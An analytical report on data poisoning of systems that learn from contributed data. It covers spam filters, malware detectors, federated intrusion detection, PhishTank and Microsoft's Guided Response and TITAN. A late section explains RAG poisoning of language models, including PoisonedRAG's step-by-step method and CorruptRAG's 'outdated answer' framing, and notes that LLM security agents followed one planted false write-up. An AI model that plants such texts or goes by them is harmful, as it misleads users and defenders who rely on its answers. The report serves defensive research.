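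For example, if a company has 6,040 genuine users and six fake ones, about 95% of 50-user samples contain no fakes. With 60 fakes, 61% of samples contain none, and with 600, fewer than 1% do. Smaller samples give more protection, but each recommender then learns from less data.

The guarantee is that if the system recommends $N$ items to a user without an attack, it will still recommend at least $r$ of them after an attacker adds a given number of fake users, whatever those fake users do. The value of $r$ differs between users and falls as the number of fake users rises. Unlike Yan and Van Roy's limit on average distortion, the guarantee applies to each user's list separately.

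The guarantee mainly protects against attacks that make recommendations worse in general. Someone promoting a single film needs only one place in the list, so even a guarantee that nine of the original ten items will remain leaves room for that film.

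## What has poisoning done to security models trained on contributed data?

In laboratory tests, poisoning 1% of the training records was enough to make a spam filter useless and to make a malware detector miss almost all malware that carried a chosen pattern. Outside the laboratory, companies have noticed people submitting false reports and odd files in bulk, but the best-known accounts of this don't show that it harmed other users.

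### Spam that makes ordinary words look suspicious

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that trains one filter on all its users' mail and retrains it about once a week. The attacker is an outsider who emails those users. He does not control the labels, because the filter correctly learns all his messages as spam.

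SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in good mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + g_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$, and $g_w$ is the share of good messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message and labels the message good, spam or unsure.

Each attack message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words and raises the scores of all of them. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 good and 5,000 spam messages, and then 101 attack messages arrive. The table leaves out a small correction that SpamBayes makes for rare words.

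| Good messages with the word | Spam with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The attacker sent 1% of all the mail but 90% of the messages that contain the rarest word, so he decides that word's score.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on a spam filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam and half real company email from Enron. After they added 101 attack messages containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter, but turning it off would let all the spam through. An English dictionary of about 98,600 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

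The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original 10,000 messages combined, so at 1% the attacker supplied about three quarters of all the words. Lam and Riedl's bots similarly made up 1.3% of the accounts but supplied a quarter of the ratings. A limit on message length would probably catch this version of the attack, but Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

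An attacker may also want to block one message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The researchers tested this on 20 randomly chosen messages, with a filter trained on 5,000 others. The attacker sent spam containing the words he could guess from the target message. When he sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew the message well could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

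Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that removes harmful messages before training. For each new message, they trained small filters on 20 messages with and without it, then compared the results on 50 others. Adding a message from the general attack reduced the number of good messages recognized correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence therefore caught all of these attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the attack aimed at a single message, because that damage may only show up when the targeted message arrives.

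Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the data. The filter then never labelled good mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

### Harmless files that hide later malware

Security companies often train malware detectors on files from sites such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. These sites run many antivirus programs on each file and share the results, which the companies use as training labels.

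*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied what an uploader could do to a detector trained this way. Antivirus programs assign the labels, so the uploader can't lie about them. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the uploader submits harmless programs that share an unusual pattern, and the detector learns that the pattern is a sign of a harmless file. Malware with the same pattern can then get through.

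They tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,351 features, such as file size. The training set had 600,000 files, half of them malicious. One detector, LightGBM, combined 100 decision trees. It detected less than half of the marked malware when 0.25% of the training files (1,500) were poisoned, and less than 3% when 1% (6,000) were poisoned. Before the attack, it had detected all of this malware.

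The detector's accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average, and false alarms hardly increased.

A neural network was harder to poison and needed a larger pattern. With 1% of the files poisoned, the network detected about 5% of the marked malware when the pattern covered 32 features, and 0.75% when the pattern covered 128. The size of the pattern mattered more than the number of poisoned files.

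These attackers could set any feature to any value that occurs in harmless files. A real attacker has to keep his programs working, and many features are very hard to change on purpose. The researchers built a tool that could reliably change 17 of them in Windows programs. These are the results for LightGBM with different limits on the attacker:

| Features he can change | What he has to work with | Poisoned share of files | Marked malware still detected |
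|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The company's model and data | 1% | Under 3% |
| Any | The company's model and data | 0.25% | Under 50% |
| Any | A substitute model | 1% | About 18% |
| 17 | Answers from the company's model | 1% | About 45% |
| 17 | A substitute model and a fifth of the data | 1% | About 89% |
| 17 | A substitute model and a fifth of the data | 4% | About 60% |

The attacker in the last two rows is probably the closest to a real outsider, and needed far more files to do much less damage. But letting 40% of marked malware through would still be a serious failure for a security product. A better-informed attacker limited to 17 features could make up for that limit by uploading more files. With 2% poisoned files, this attacker did about as well as one with free choice of features did with 1%.

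The most effective version of the attack on LightGBM used feature values that hardly ever occur together. No honest file in the dataset matched more than the first three or four features of the pattern, so the poisoned files are relatively easy to find and remove. Another version used combinations that hundreds or thousands of honest files already had, which hid the poisoned files much better. Severi and colleagues also report effective attacks on detectors for PDF and Android malware, and they conclude that such attacks are difficult to defend against completely.

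All these percentages are shares of files, and one person can upload thousands of files. Severi and colleagues say that companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for good detection, and poisoning 1% of a 100-million-file training set would take a million files. An attacker might need far fewer if the number of poisoned files matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. The EMBER results can't show whether the same is true of malware detectors, because the training set was always the same size.

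### Detectors trained by home gateways

Network traffic is private, so researchers have also proposed federated learning for intrusion detection, which uses a model to detect signs of an attack in the traffic. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) considers clients such as home security gateways. Each gateway monitors the traffic of a home's smart devices, trains a detection model on it and sends in the result.

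A gateway like this learns from whatever traffic the devices produce, so someone who hacks a cheap camera could feed it bad examples without taking over the gateway.

*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) tests poisoning on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The malicious clients flipped all their labels, multiplied their updates by a negative number, or tried to cancel out the shared model. The researchers tried several robust aggregation rules as defenses, and the median looked promising but didn't solve the problem.

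The median had also done badly on handwritten digits when honest clients' data differed a lot. The researchers chose N-BaIoT partly because its devices vary so much.

*Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* studies label flipping in systems with several levels, where groups of clients combine their updates before passing them on. One malicious client among 1,000 is 0.1% of the whole system but 10% of a group of ten, so a robust rule applied within the group has to withstand the larger share.

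Attackers can also use poisoning to make a security system block legitimate traffic. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking internet worms based on traffic from suspicious computers. The attacker first made a computer look suspicious, then used it to send traffic that resembled legitimate use. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked legitimate traffic. The attacker didn't need to control any particular share of the network, because Autograph learned its rules only from computers it had already flagged as suspicious.

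### Are security models easier to poison?

The malware detectors weren't clearly easier to poison than image models or recommenders. Severi and colleagues poisoned 0.25% to 4% of the training files. Wang and colleagues planted errors on rare inputs when 0.5% to 1% of federated clients were malicious, and the segment attack on horror fans worked with fake profiles equal to 1% of users. Because these percentages count different things, we can only say they are roughly similar.

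Poisoning language models took a much smaller share of the training data. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, about a seventieth of the lowest share in the table above. That lowest share was 1,500 files, only six times as many as 250 documents, so much of the difference in shares comes from the size of the training sets.

There are also reasons why a malware backdoor might need more examples. Malware carrying the backdoor pattern still has the features that identify it as malicious, so the pattern has to outweigh them. A trigger phrase that makes a language model write gibberish has much less evidence to overcome. The malware author also has to keep the programs working and can't choose their labels.

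Spam filters are unusually easy to contribute to. Anyone who knows an address can send a message, and a filter that retrains on all incoming mail will learn from it. SpamBayes also keeps a separate score for each word, so an attacker can change the scores of thousands of rare words without outnumbering the honest mail as a whole. A filter that also uses other evidence, such as the sender's reputation, should be harder to disable this way.

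### Mass false reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers abused this feature. Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail, and it recorded at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

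This attacker can get spam labelled as good mail, which Nelson and colleagues did not allow their attacker to do. They had expected such attacks to be stronger, because these could put spam directly into people's inboxes.

Google observed the false reports, but their purpose is an inference, although it is hard to think of another reason for spammers to file them. Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the share of all reports that were false, and he doesn't say that any attempt changed what Gmail blocked. We can't infer much from the repeated attempts either, because spammers might try again after a success or a failure.

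Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. He also suggests comparing every new model with the previous one before release, and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. However, he reports a very active black market in accounts and internet addresses, and says limits on each account's activity are a major reason for its growth.

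Attackers can also use feedback to harm honest people. Bursztein mentions sellers who discuss how to get Google to penalize a competitor, and a group from the forum 4chan that gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in 2017. As far as we know, those ratings didn't train a security model, but they show that many real people can coordinate false feedback without fake users.

### Who votes on PhishTank?

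PhishTank is a public list of phishing websites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Anyone can register, report an address and vote on whether other people's reports are correct. Once an address has enough votes, PhishTank publishes the decision, which other security tools can use.

Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 addresses that people reported between February and September 2007. A total of 3,798 users took part, but a few did most of the work:

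| Group | Share of users | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 moderators | 0.7% | 74% of 881,511 votes |
| Two anti-phishing organisations | 0.05% | 62% of reported addresses |

The moderators cast about 26,000 votes each on average, and everyone else about 60. Moore and Clayton argue that the usual reasoning about Byzantine faults therefore doesn't apply, because an attacker could undermine the system by taking over one very active account. They thought phishers were probably not organised enough to bribe moderators.

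An address on PhishTank received only about five votes on average, so a few false votes could in principle matter a lot. However, moderators took part in nearly every decision, and PhishTank's developers told the researchers that they gave more weight to users who had been accurate in the past.

Moore and Clayton considered several defences and found problems with all of them:

- A limit on votes per user would stop the most useful volunteers, and an attacker could open more accounts.
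- A good voting record is easy to earn, because 97% of the reported addresses really were phishing sites.
- Excluding everyone with more than 5% invalid reports would remove 44% of the people who submit addresses. The user with the most reports also had the most invalid ones, 578.

One suggested defense was for PhishTank to rely on its moderators alone if it suspected an attack. This would make PhishTank much less open, but the moderators were already casting most of the votes.

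Moore and Clayton didn't observe anyone manipulating PhishTank's votes. They found 161 users who had voted mostly on disputed addresses, and these users had voted on the same addresses nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. One person with many accounts could produce this pattern, but the researchers thought it more likely that honest people were making the same mistakes. They couldn't check, because PhishTank didn't publish how each person had voted.

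The researchers found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of them, it had wrongly listed legitimate sites as phishing, including the main addresses of eBay and several banks. In the other three, it had cleared phishing sites. Twelve of the reversed decisions had been unanimous. There may have been more reversals, because PhishTank overwrote its old decisions and the researchers only began checking for reversals partway through the study.

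These errors could have led security tools to block real banks' websites or let people visit phishing sites. Moore and Clayton didn't measure whether this happened, and they give no evidence that an attacker caused any of the errors.

*Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) found that participation in Web of Trust, where users rate the safety of websites, was very uneven, as it was in PhishTank. Web of Trust still identified more bad sites than three automated services did, so a service can benefit from user ratings even when a small group supplies most of them.

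### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

The case that looks most like the malware experiments is "VirusTotal Poisoning", which is dated to 2020 in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The American research organisation MITRE maintains the catalogue.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks people's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples in a short time to a popular file-sharing platform, named as VirusTotal in the catalogue's title. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same recorded creation time. The researchers found that somebody had turned one original file into many variants using a program that rewrites code automatically. Some of the variants didn't run, but security products still classified them as the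 same ransomware.

There is therefore good evidence that somebody produced these files in bulk, but much weaker evidence that they did it to poison a model. MITRE lists the person responsible as unknown, and the same uploads could have come from someone testing how well antivirus programs recognize altered files.

We also don't know what a poisoner would have gained. Severi and colleagues' attacker uploads harmless files so that a detector will miss malware later. The files in MITRE's case were labelled malicious, so a detector that learned from them might raise false alarms about harmless files with similar code, or rely too heavily on traces left by the rewriting program. MITRE's account doesn't identify a model that learned from the files, a detector that got worse or a customer who was harmed. It also doesn't give the number of files, so we can't compare the case with the 0.25% or 1%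 in the experiments.

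## How well do these threat models fit a security service with many customers?

A security service that pools its customers' verdicts works more like a recommender than federated learning, because the customers send verdicts and the vendor trains the model. However, it has far fewer contributors than a large film site, and becoming a contributor costs more. The published percentages of malicious contributors from both fields are a poor guide to how many an attacker would need here, especially for a file that hardly any customer has seen, where a single false verdict might be enough.

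### What Microsoft's customers contribute

Microsoft's Guided Response, the service that learns from analysts' past grades, is unusually well documented. Freitas and Gharib explain that it suggests grades, lists similar past incidents, and recommends actions such as isolating a computer.

They also released GUIDE, a dataset covering two weeks in one of the regions where the service runs. It contains about 1 million incidents from 6,100 organisations, or roughly 160 per organisation. The customers' own analysts graded the incidents as true, false or benign positives, and for 26,000 alarms GUIDE also records what they did in response.

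The model learns to predict these grades. Each week, the software converts every incident into tens of thousands of columns that record the organisation, the detectors that raised the alarms and 67 numerical features, among other things. It compresses these columns into about 40 numbers and trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. In GUIDE's region, Microsoft trained and tested the model on about 46,000 graded incidents. Analysts see a suggested grade only when the model's confidence is high enough for about 90% of such suggestions to be right, which leaves 59% of incidents without one.

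Microsoft also keeps a shared table of reputations. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes TITAN, a system that scores files, internet addresses, emails and similar items from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). By June 2025, Microsoft was also using these scores for recommendations in Guided Response (Zeevi, 2025, *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*).

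Freitas and Gharib didn't test whether a customer could poison either system, so any estimate of the risk has to start from how the systems work. An attacker might need a smaller or larger share of malicious customers than the published studies found, so those figures could understate or overstate the risk.

### Few tenants, and unequal ones

On a film site, an attacker may be able to open another account for almost nothing. To add a fake tenant to a security service, he probably needs a subscription and computers that raise alarms for him to grade, or he could steal an analyst's password at a real customer. Recommender studies that let the attacker add hundreds of fake users therefore overstate the risk. Federated learning among organisations is a better comparison, although a security vendor's customers haven't negotiated a contract with one another.

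The regions in TITAN's evaluation had between 398 and about 18,000 tenants, which is more participants than a typical cross-silo federated system has but far fewer than a large phone system has. One malicious tenant among GUIDE's 6,100 is 0.016%, which exceeds the 0.01% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning on phones. In TITAN's smallest region, one tenant is 0.25%. Using percentages from phone systems to rule out even one attacker would therefore understate the risk.

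Tenants also contribute very unequally. Freitas and Gharib say that customers vary a lot in how often they grade incidents and which kinds they grade. They don't say how much the largest customers contribute, but on PhishTank 25 moderators cast most of the votes. In GUIDE's region, 460 incidents make up 1% of the graded incidents used for the model, and one busy tenant could grade that many alone. A percentage of accounts understates what such a tenant can do, so the studies of spam filters and malware detectors are better guides because they count records instead.

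Client sampling limits an attacker's influence in federated learning on phones, because each phone misses most rounds, but it offers no protection here. Guided Response can train on any graded incident from the past 7 to 180 days, depending on the region, so an attacker can influence every weekly model, as a member of a cross-silo system can. With a 180-day window, one false grade could be used to train about 25 models before it expires. Results that depend on attackers missing most rounds therefore understate the risk.

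### A cap that could help the attacker

Guided Response samples at most 1,000 incidents for each combination of detectors and grade. This stops one tenant from flooding the training data with a single type of incident. But because the cap applies to each grade separately, it can also make a minority grade look much more common than it is.

Suppose honest customers grade 50,000 incidents of one type as true positives. An attacker sets off the same detectors 1,000 times in his own tenant and grades those incidents as false positives.

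| | Graded true positive | Graded false positive | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| After the cap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

This example is hypothetical, and the model might still tell the two groups apart by their other features. But it shows why a limit introduced to save memory isn't necessarily a defence. A limit on the number of incidents from each tenant would reduce the attacker's share instead of increasing it.

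### Verdicts and the evidence behind them

A tenant in Guided Response sends grades, not model updates, so it can't multiply its contribution by ten or by $10^{20}$. Experiments in which one federated client takes over a model therefore overstate the risk. The data poisoning results, in which attackers needed a much larger share of clients, are more relevant.

A grade resembles a film rating, but the tenant also has some control over what he is grading, because he can run files on his own computers and cause the incidents himself. In this he resembles the uploader in Severi and colleagues' malware experiments, but he can also choose the label. The percentages from those experiments may therefore understate the risk from a tenant whose grades go straight into training.

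On the other hand, the vendor receives the evidence behind each alarm. GUIDE includes 33 types of evidence, such as files, web addresses and user accounts. The vendor can look up a file and check what other detectors found. A federated server receives only model updates, so it often can't tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. Federated results therefore overstate the risk for any verdict that the vendor actually checks. Recommender studies also fit poorly here, because nobody can verify whether a user liked a film.

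Honest tenants still disagree, as clients do in federated learning. In GUIDE's region, 81% of the model's errors involved the benign positive grade. Freitas and Gharib attribute this to the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to use the grade inconsistently even within one organisation. An attacker who grades real threats as benign positives can therefore pass for an honest tenant who disagrees. Results from federated systems whose honest clients have similar data understate this risk.

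The model can allow for some of this because the organisation is one of its inputs. If it learned that one tenant labels everything benign, it could apply that pattern to that tenant alone, and a tenant that lied would mostly distort its own results. But the software merges organisations with fewer than ten alarms into one group, and compressing everything into 40 numbers probably also removes most of what identifies a single tenant.

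### Changing one verdict

Malware writers mainly want the service to classify their own files as safe, and they gain little if the model gets worse at everything else. Research on backdoors and on promoting a single film therefore fits better than research on general damage. The theoretical limits of a quarter or a half of all clients understate the risk, because they concern attacks that stop a model from learning altogether.

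Before Microsoft uses a new Guided Response model, it checks that overall performance is within a few percentage points of the previous one. This would probably catch a ruined model but miss a single changed verdict. A changed verdict could also pass for one of the model's ordinary errors. In a test on GUIDE's region, the model graded 220 of 1,149 real threats (19%) as false or benign positives. Freitas and Gharib call such mistakes rare, but they are measuring them as a share of all incidents (2.4%). The low-confidence filter probably removes some of these mistakes before analysts see them.

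An attacker who is also a customer can see the model's output. Guided Response updates its suggestions every 15 minutes, so he can cause several versions of an incident in his own tenant and compare the grades. Such feedback can help a lot. Severi and colleagues' attackers hid far more malware when they could query the company's detector than when they had only a substitute and a fifth of the data. Results for attackers who can't query the model therefore understate the risk.

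However, white-box results overstate the risk because they assume the attacker has the whole model, and a malicious customer learns less than that. He gets no suggestion when the model is unsure, and he has to wait for the next weekly training to see how his false grades changed the model. If the model has learned his tenant's habits, the grade he sees may also differ from the one other customers would get.

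### Who decides which grade is right?

Guided Response uses customers' grades both to train the model and to test it. The software sets aside 20% of the graded incidents for the test, so some of the attacker's false grades will probably end up there. The model then scores better if it has learned to repeat them.

TITAN has more independent sources. Its ground truth comes from signatures of known threats, expert checks, very reliable detectors, customer feedback and scores calculated from reports by many organisations. This makes it more like the federated defences in which the server has some trusted data. Studies in which contributors supply every label overstate the risk to TITAN for items that its trusted sources cover.

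The published test scores for Guided Response measure how well the model agrees with customers, so they don't show how well it would do if some customers lied. Microsoft's experts also reviewed 1,000 incidents, but they checked the similar incidents that Guided Response recommends, not the grades it suggests. They found that 94% of the recommended incidents were relevant.

### Six tenants out of 6,000

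In a hypothetical service with 6,000 tenants, one attacker controls six of them, or 0.1%. Only 120 honest tenants ever send feedback. The service decides whether a file is harmless by a simple majority of the tenants that have judged it.

| What the percentage counts | Malicious | Honest | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants | 6 | 5,994 | 0.1% |
| Tenants that send feedback | 6 | 120 | 4.8% |
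| Tenants that have judged a rare file | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Tenants that have judged a new file | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The attacker wins the vote on the rare file six to five. If no honest tenant has judged a file, he needs only one of his six tenants to vote.

More customers don't help unless they have seen the file. If the service grows to 60,000 tenants, the attacker's share falls to 0.01%, but he still wins the vote by six to five. Films with few ratings have the same weakness in user-based recommenders, but a malware author can also make his file rare by producing a slightly different version for each victim. He can then vote on each version before anybody else has seen it.

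The service could wait for ten verdicts before it clears a file. The six malicious tenants would then be too few on their own, but the service would also ignore honest verdicts on rare harmless files and keep raising false alarms about them. Honest tenants who misjudge the attacker's file might also help him reach ten.

Guided Response's majority rule settles conflicting grades within one incident, which belongs to one organisation, so it isn't a vote like this. The model then learns from many incidents, and the danger to a rare file therefore depends on how the service uses each verdict.

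### Retraining or a reputation table

In retraining, each verdict is one record among tens of thousands, and it affects another customer's file only if the two incidents share features. A single false verdict will therefore rarely change the result, so an attacker has to supply enough records to teach the model a false pattern. Severi and colleagues poisoned between 0.25% and 4% of the training files. The same share of 46,000 incidents would be 115 to 1,840. The two systems use different features and models, so these numbers give only a rough idea of scale, but a few tenants could produce that many incidents.

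The feature that lists similar past incidents is much safer in this respect. It searches only the customer's own history, so one customer can't insert a false example into another's list.

A reputation table keeps an entry for each item, and verdicts on other items don't dilute a false one. TITAN calculates some of its starting scores from several counts:

- how many organisations have seen the item, and how many have confirmed it as a threat
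- how many security products and detection rules have flagged it
- how many alarms involve it, and how many of those analysts graded as true, false or benign positives

Microsoft keeps the weights secret, but they matter a lot. A tenant counts only once as an organisation but could grade hundreds of alarms about the same item, so a table that mainly counts organisations is harder for one tenant to manipulate than one that mainly counts alarms.

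TITAN also passes scores between related items, such as an internet address and the block of addresses it belongs to. Items with a starting score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 keep it. Each other item repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the score of neighbour $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between the two items.

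Suppose a block has equally strong links to three addresses, with scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The block's score is (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.35, which counts as unknown. If false verdicts lower the malicious address's score from 0.95 to 0.05, the block's score also falls to 0.05, which counts as harmless, so attacking one address improves the reputation of the whole block. This example leaves out TITAN's final adjustment of the scores.

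TITAN keeps the link between an alarm and an internet address for at most 12 hours, and between an alarm and a file for at most a week. The attacker would therefore have to keep renewing his false evidence, but the genuine evidence against him expires just as quickly.

False accusations are also a risk. TITAN's recommendations cover internet addresses and email senders, so a tenant who got a competitor's address rated malicious might cause other customers to block it. Nuke attacks on recommenders are the closest comparison, but being blocked could harm a business much more than dropping out of a list harms a film.

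### Text that a language model searches

A security assistant can also search a store of documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes assistants that use RAG because the underlying model's knowledge goes out of date.

The store can contain millions of texts, but the model reads only a few for each question. A typical search program turns the question and every text into lists of numbers, scores each text by how well its list matches the question's, and passes the top five or so to the model. The other texts don't affect the answer, because the system doesn't average them with the ones the model reads.

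Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how an attacker can exploit this without access to the stored texts, the search program or the model that answers:

1. He picks a question and the false answer he wants.
2. He asks a language model to write a short passage that supports the false answer.
3. He checks that a model gives that answer after reading the passage, and generates another passage if it doesn't.
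4. He puts the question itself at the start of the passage, so that the search ranks it highly.

Zou and colleagues added five such texts for each question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection. The model gave the attacker's answer for 91% to 99% of the questions, depending on the collection. The attack still worked 94% to 100% of the time on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, so using a larger collection offered almost no protection.

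In the main tests, the search returned five texts for the model to read, so the attacker's five could fill all the places. The attack worked less often when the search returned more, because the extra texts were honest. It was also weaker against an agent that searched in several steps, with success rates between 52% and 72%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduced the number of false texts to one per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, adds a claim that many documents contain an outdated answer and that the latest data confirm the new one. The honest texts then seem to support the attacker, because they contain the answer the attacker calls outdated.

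| Attack | False texts per question | Clean texts in the store | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 91% to 99% |
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | 1 | Same three datasets | 69% to 83% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | Same three datasets | 92% to 98% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | About 120 to 9,139 | 61% to 91% |

The first row is for PaLM 2 and the next two are for GPT-4o-mini, so part of the difference between five texts and one may come from the model. CorruptRAG succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time across the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. It worked about as well when the search returned 30 texts as when it returned five.

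Zhang and colleagues then added correct texts to the store as a defence. On one dataset, this reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG, using one malicious text, from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. A language model used to detect malicious texts caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's and wrongly flagged 20% of legitimate ones. The same detector caught 95% of texts that contained explicit instructions on what to answer.

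*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these attacks, makes the false update more convincing. Each false text acknowledges the old answer, invents events that changed it and names several authorities that supposedly agree. However, the main experiments used only small parts of the usual collections. In one, 100 false texts for 100 different questions were added to about 120 honest ones, so nearly half the store was false. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a large store than the earlier studies.

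### One false security write-up

These attacks mostly targeted general knowledge questions and older models. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested newer models on security tasks. The agents searched 8,651 write-ups about software vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The attacker added one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to prepare.

The agents used models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In a comparison on puzzles from hacking contests, the agents followed the false write-up in all 23 runs when no correct one on the subject was available. Some overlooked a real vulnerability, and others pursued the wrong target.

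The agents did better when they could check the claim. In one test, an agent found the false write-up but rejected it because the program's source code contradicted it. In another, the agent believed a false claim about an outside component it couldn't inspect. A newer Claude model also rejected some claims that an older one had accepted, probably because it knew more or reasoned better.

Park and colleagues tried telling the agents to verify claims and letting them search several sources. Both measures helped when good evidence existed, but worked less well for new vulnerabilities that few people had written about. As with rare files, one false document has the most influence when no accurate ones contradict it.

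The researchers made the attack easier by withholding correct write-ups where necessary and, in some tests, by giving the false one directly to the model. The agents' task was also to break into systems, not to grade customers' alarms. The results show that a false document can mislead current security agents, but they don't measure how often a customer could get one into a vendor's store.

Who can read and write to the store matters as much as its size. Customers can upload their own response guidelines to Microsoft's Security Copilot, but only security administrators can upload or approve them, according to Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization*. The guidelines are specific to one organisation, so a false one should mainly harm the customer that uploaded it. The risk would be much greater if a vendor put analysts' comments from all its customers into one store.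 None of these RAG studies tested a store that a vendor fills with its customers' text, so their success rates apply only if the attacker's text gets into the store.

### Do telemetry and review protect the pool?

Security vendors have a good argument that their services are harder to poison than a film-rating site. They collect telemetry (automatic reports from the computers and networks they protect), so they don't have to rely on customers' opinions. Microsoft analyses more than 24 trillion security signals a day, according to Zeevi. If one customer labels well-known ransomware as harmless, signatures, detectors and other customers' reports all contradict that label.

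Suppose that in the hypothetical vote, the vendor's own evidence that a file is malicious counts as much as $w$ honest verdicts, and $h$ honest tenants have also judged the file correctly. The attacker then needs more than $h + w$ false verdicts. With five honest verdicts and $w = 20$, he needs 26 of the 6,000 tenants (about 0.4%) instead of six.

But a vendor with trillions of signals may have none about a particular new file. In TITAN's evaluation, an average of 39% of items had no clear starting score, with a high of 54% in one region. TITAN can still estimate a score from related items, but that is weaker evidence than a direct match with known malware. If $w$ is zero, the attacker again wins with six tenants. If the malware looks harmless to the vendor's detectors, $w$ is negative and the attacker needs even fewer.

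Telemetry isn't fully independent of the attacker either, because some of it comes from the attacker's own tenant. TITAN takes in alarms from detection rules that customers write and from security products made by other companies. A malicious tenant may therefore be able to create supporting evidence as well as false grades. The vendor can reduce this risk by giving more weight to evidence from its own tests and from long-standing customers, but an attacker who has taken over a long-standing customer would benefit from that trust.

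Expert review is a stronger protection where it happens. Freitas and Gharib report that Microsoft was right 99% of the time when it automatically stopped an attack based on TITAN's intelligence, according to customer feedback and experts' checks of thousands of incidents. This is good evidence that TITAN seldom blocks harmless activity under normal conditions. But Microsoft didn't measure the figure during a poisoning attack, and it doesn't count malicious items that TITAN wrongly cleared, which is the error a malware author wants.

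Experts also can't check everything. TITAN identifies millions of high-risk items each week, and much of its value comes from warning other customers soon after the first one sees a threat. If Microsoft waited for an expert to confirm every warning, many customers would get the warnings too late. It would be more practical to review only the cases where customers' verdicts would clear something the vendor's own detectors had flagged as malicious. This would make the attack on the rare file much harder, but it wouldn't help with a new file that no detector had flagged.
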